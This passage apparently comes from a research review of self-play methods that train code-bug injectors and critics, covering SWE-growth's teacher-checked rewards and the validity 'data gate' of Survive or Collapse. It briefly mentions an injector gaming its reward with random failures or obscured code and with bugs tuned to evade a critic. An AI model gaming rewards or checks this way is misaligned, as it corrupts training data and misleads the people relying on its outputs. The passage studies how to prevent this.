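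Accidental bugs don't adapt to a critic, although researchers could keep only the ones it misses. Sonwane and colleagues also expect agents to produce fewer of these bugs as they get better at adding features.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains its injector, but uses a second model to judge which bugs are worth learning from. The injector starts by imitating reversed repairs, which turn working code back into buggy code. A student model and a frozen teacher then try to fix each new bug four times. The injector earns a reward of 1 if the student always fails but the teacher succeeds at least twice, or if the student sometimes succeeds but the teacher succeeds more often. The student can learn from the first kind of bug by imitating solutions, and from the second by comparing successes and failures.

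Starting from 101 real issues, the student improved from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro. A version of SSR's self-play reached 29.1% with the same model, and adding teacher demonstrations raised that to 29.9%.

Unlike an adversarial injector, this one learned to write easier bugs. The student solved 8.7% of the frozen injector's bugs in all four attempts, compared with 24.0% of the trained injector's, and the teacher's share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 23 and 25 bugs. The teacher is there to show that a bug can be solved, which discourages tricks such as random failures or hopelessly obscured code, but its success doesn't show that anyone would make the mistake.

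In an early experiment by Liang and colleagues, the student had mixed results on only 13 of 63 bugs. Those 13 came from a few of the original issues, even though the sample was balanced across four programming languages. Liang and colleagues don't count types of bug, but this result shows that selecting bugs by difficulty can discard much of the injector's initial variety.

### Filtering the training pool

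Rewards influence what an injector writes, but a filter can control what reaches the critic regardless of the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) calls such a filter a data gate and compares its effect with the reward's. In the study, one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model acts as both question proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times.

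The solver's reward depended either on the program's true output (a grounded reward) or on agreement among the solver's own 16 answers. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every valid expression has exactly one value. The ranges below cover two versions of the proposer's reward.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
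|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | True output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

"Collapse" in this study means a loss of accuracy, not of variety. Without the gate, the Python proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run, and the solver learned nothing useful about them even with a grounded reward. Such programs can't exist in the artificial language, where solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The abstract's claim that no reward is sufficient without the gate therefore holds for Python but not for the artificial language.

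Training a critic carries a similar danger if a harmless edit enters the data labeled as an error. Pu and colleagues trained with the agreement reward and let a fixed share of rejected programs through to test how much leakage training could withstand. Accuracy was 0.674 with no leakage, 0.668 with 5%, 0.651 with 20% and 0.004 with 40%. In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy had fallen to 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for the strict gate. That is much worse than the run with 5% leakage from the start, so the point at which leakage becomes harmful is uncertain.

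The share of bad examples in the pool can be much larger than the leakage rate. Only 21.5% of the edits from SPC's injector were valid before reinforcement learning. If a gate admitted all of those and 5% of the invalid ones, about 15% of the pool would carry a false label. With 20% leakage, about 42% would.

A strict gate can also admit too few new questions. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and the solver mostly practiced on old questions. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to the requirement that questions suit the solver's ability, and they recommend adding outside tasks instead of relaxing the validity test. They didn't measure how varied the few admitted questions were.

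Their gate tests validity, but a gate can also limit each flaw family's share. Suppose a collapsed injector has written 10,000 valid errors: 9,000 off-by-one edits, 900 flipped signs and 100 missing preconditions. A random sample of 2,000 would have an effective number of 1.4 families. If the gate instead admits 2,000 errors and limits each family to half of them, it can admit 1,000, 900 and 100, which raises the effective number to 2.4. The critic then gets 100 missing preconditions instead of about 20.

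The cap doesn't correct the injector itself. If off-by-one edits still earn the full reward after the gate discards them, the injector will keep writing them, and the gate will discard more and more of its output. SWE-growth avoids this by rewarding its injector only for bugs that enter a training pool. Reaching equal shares by filtering alone would take about 66,700 valid errors from this injector to get 667 missing preconditions. Requesting missing preconditions in the prompt would usually take far fewer attempts, if the injector can still write them.
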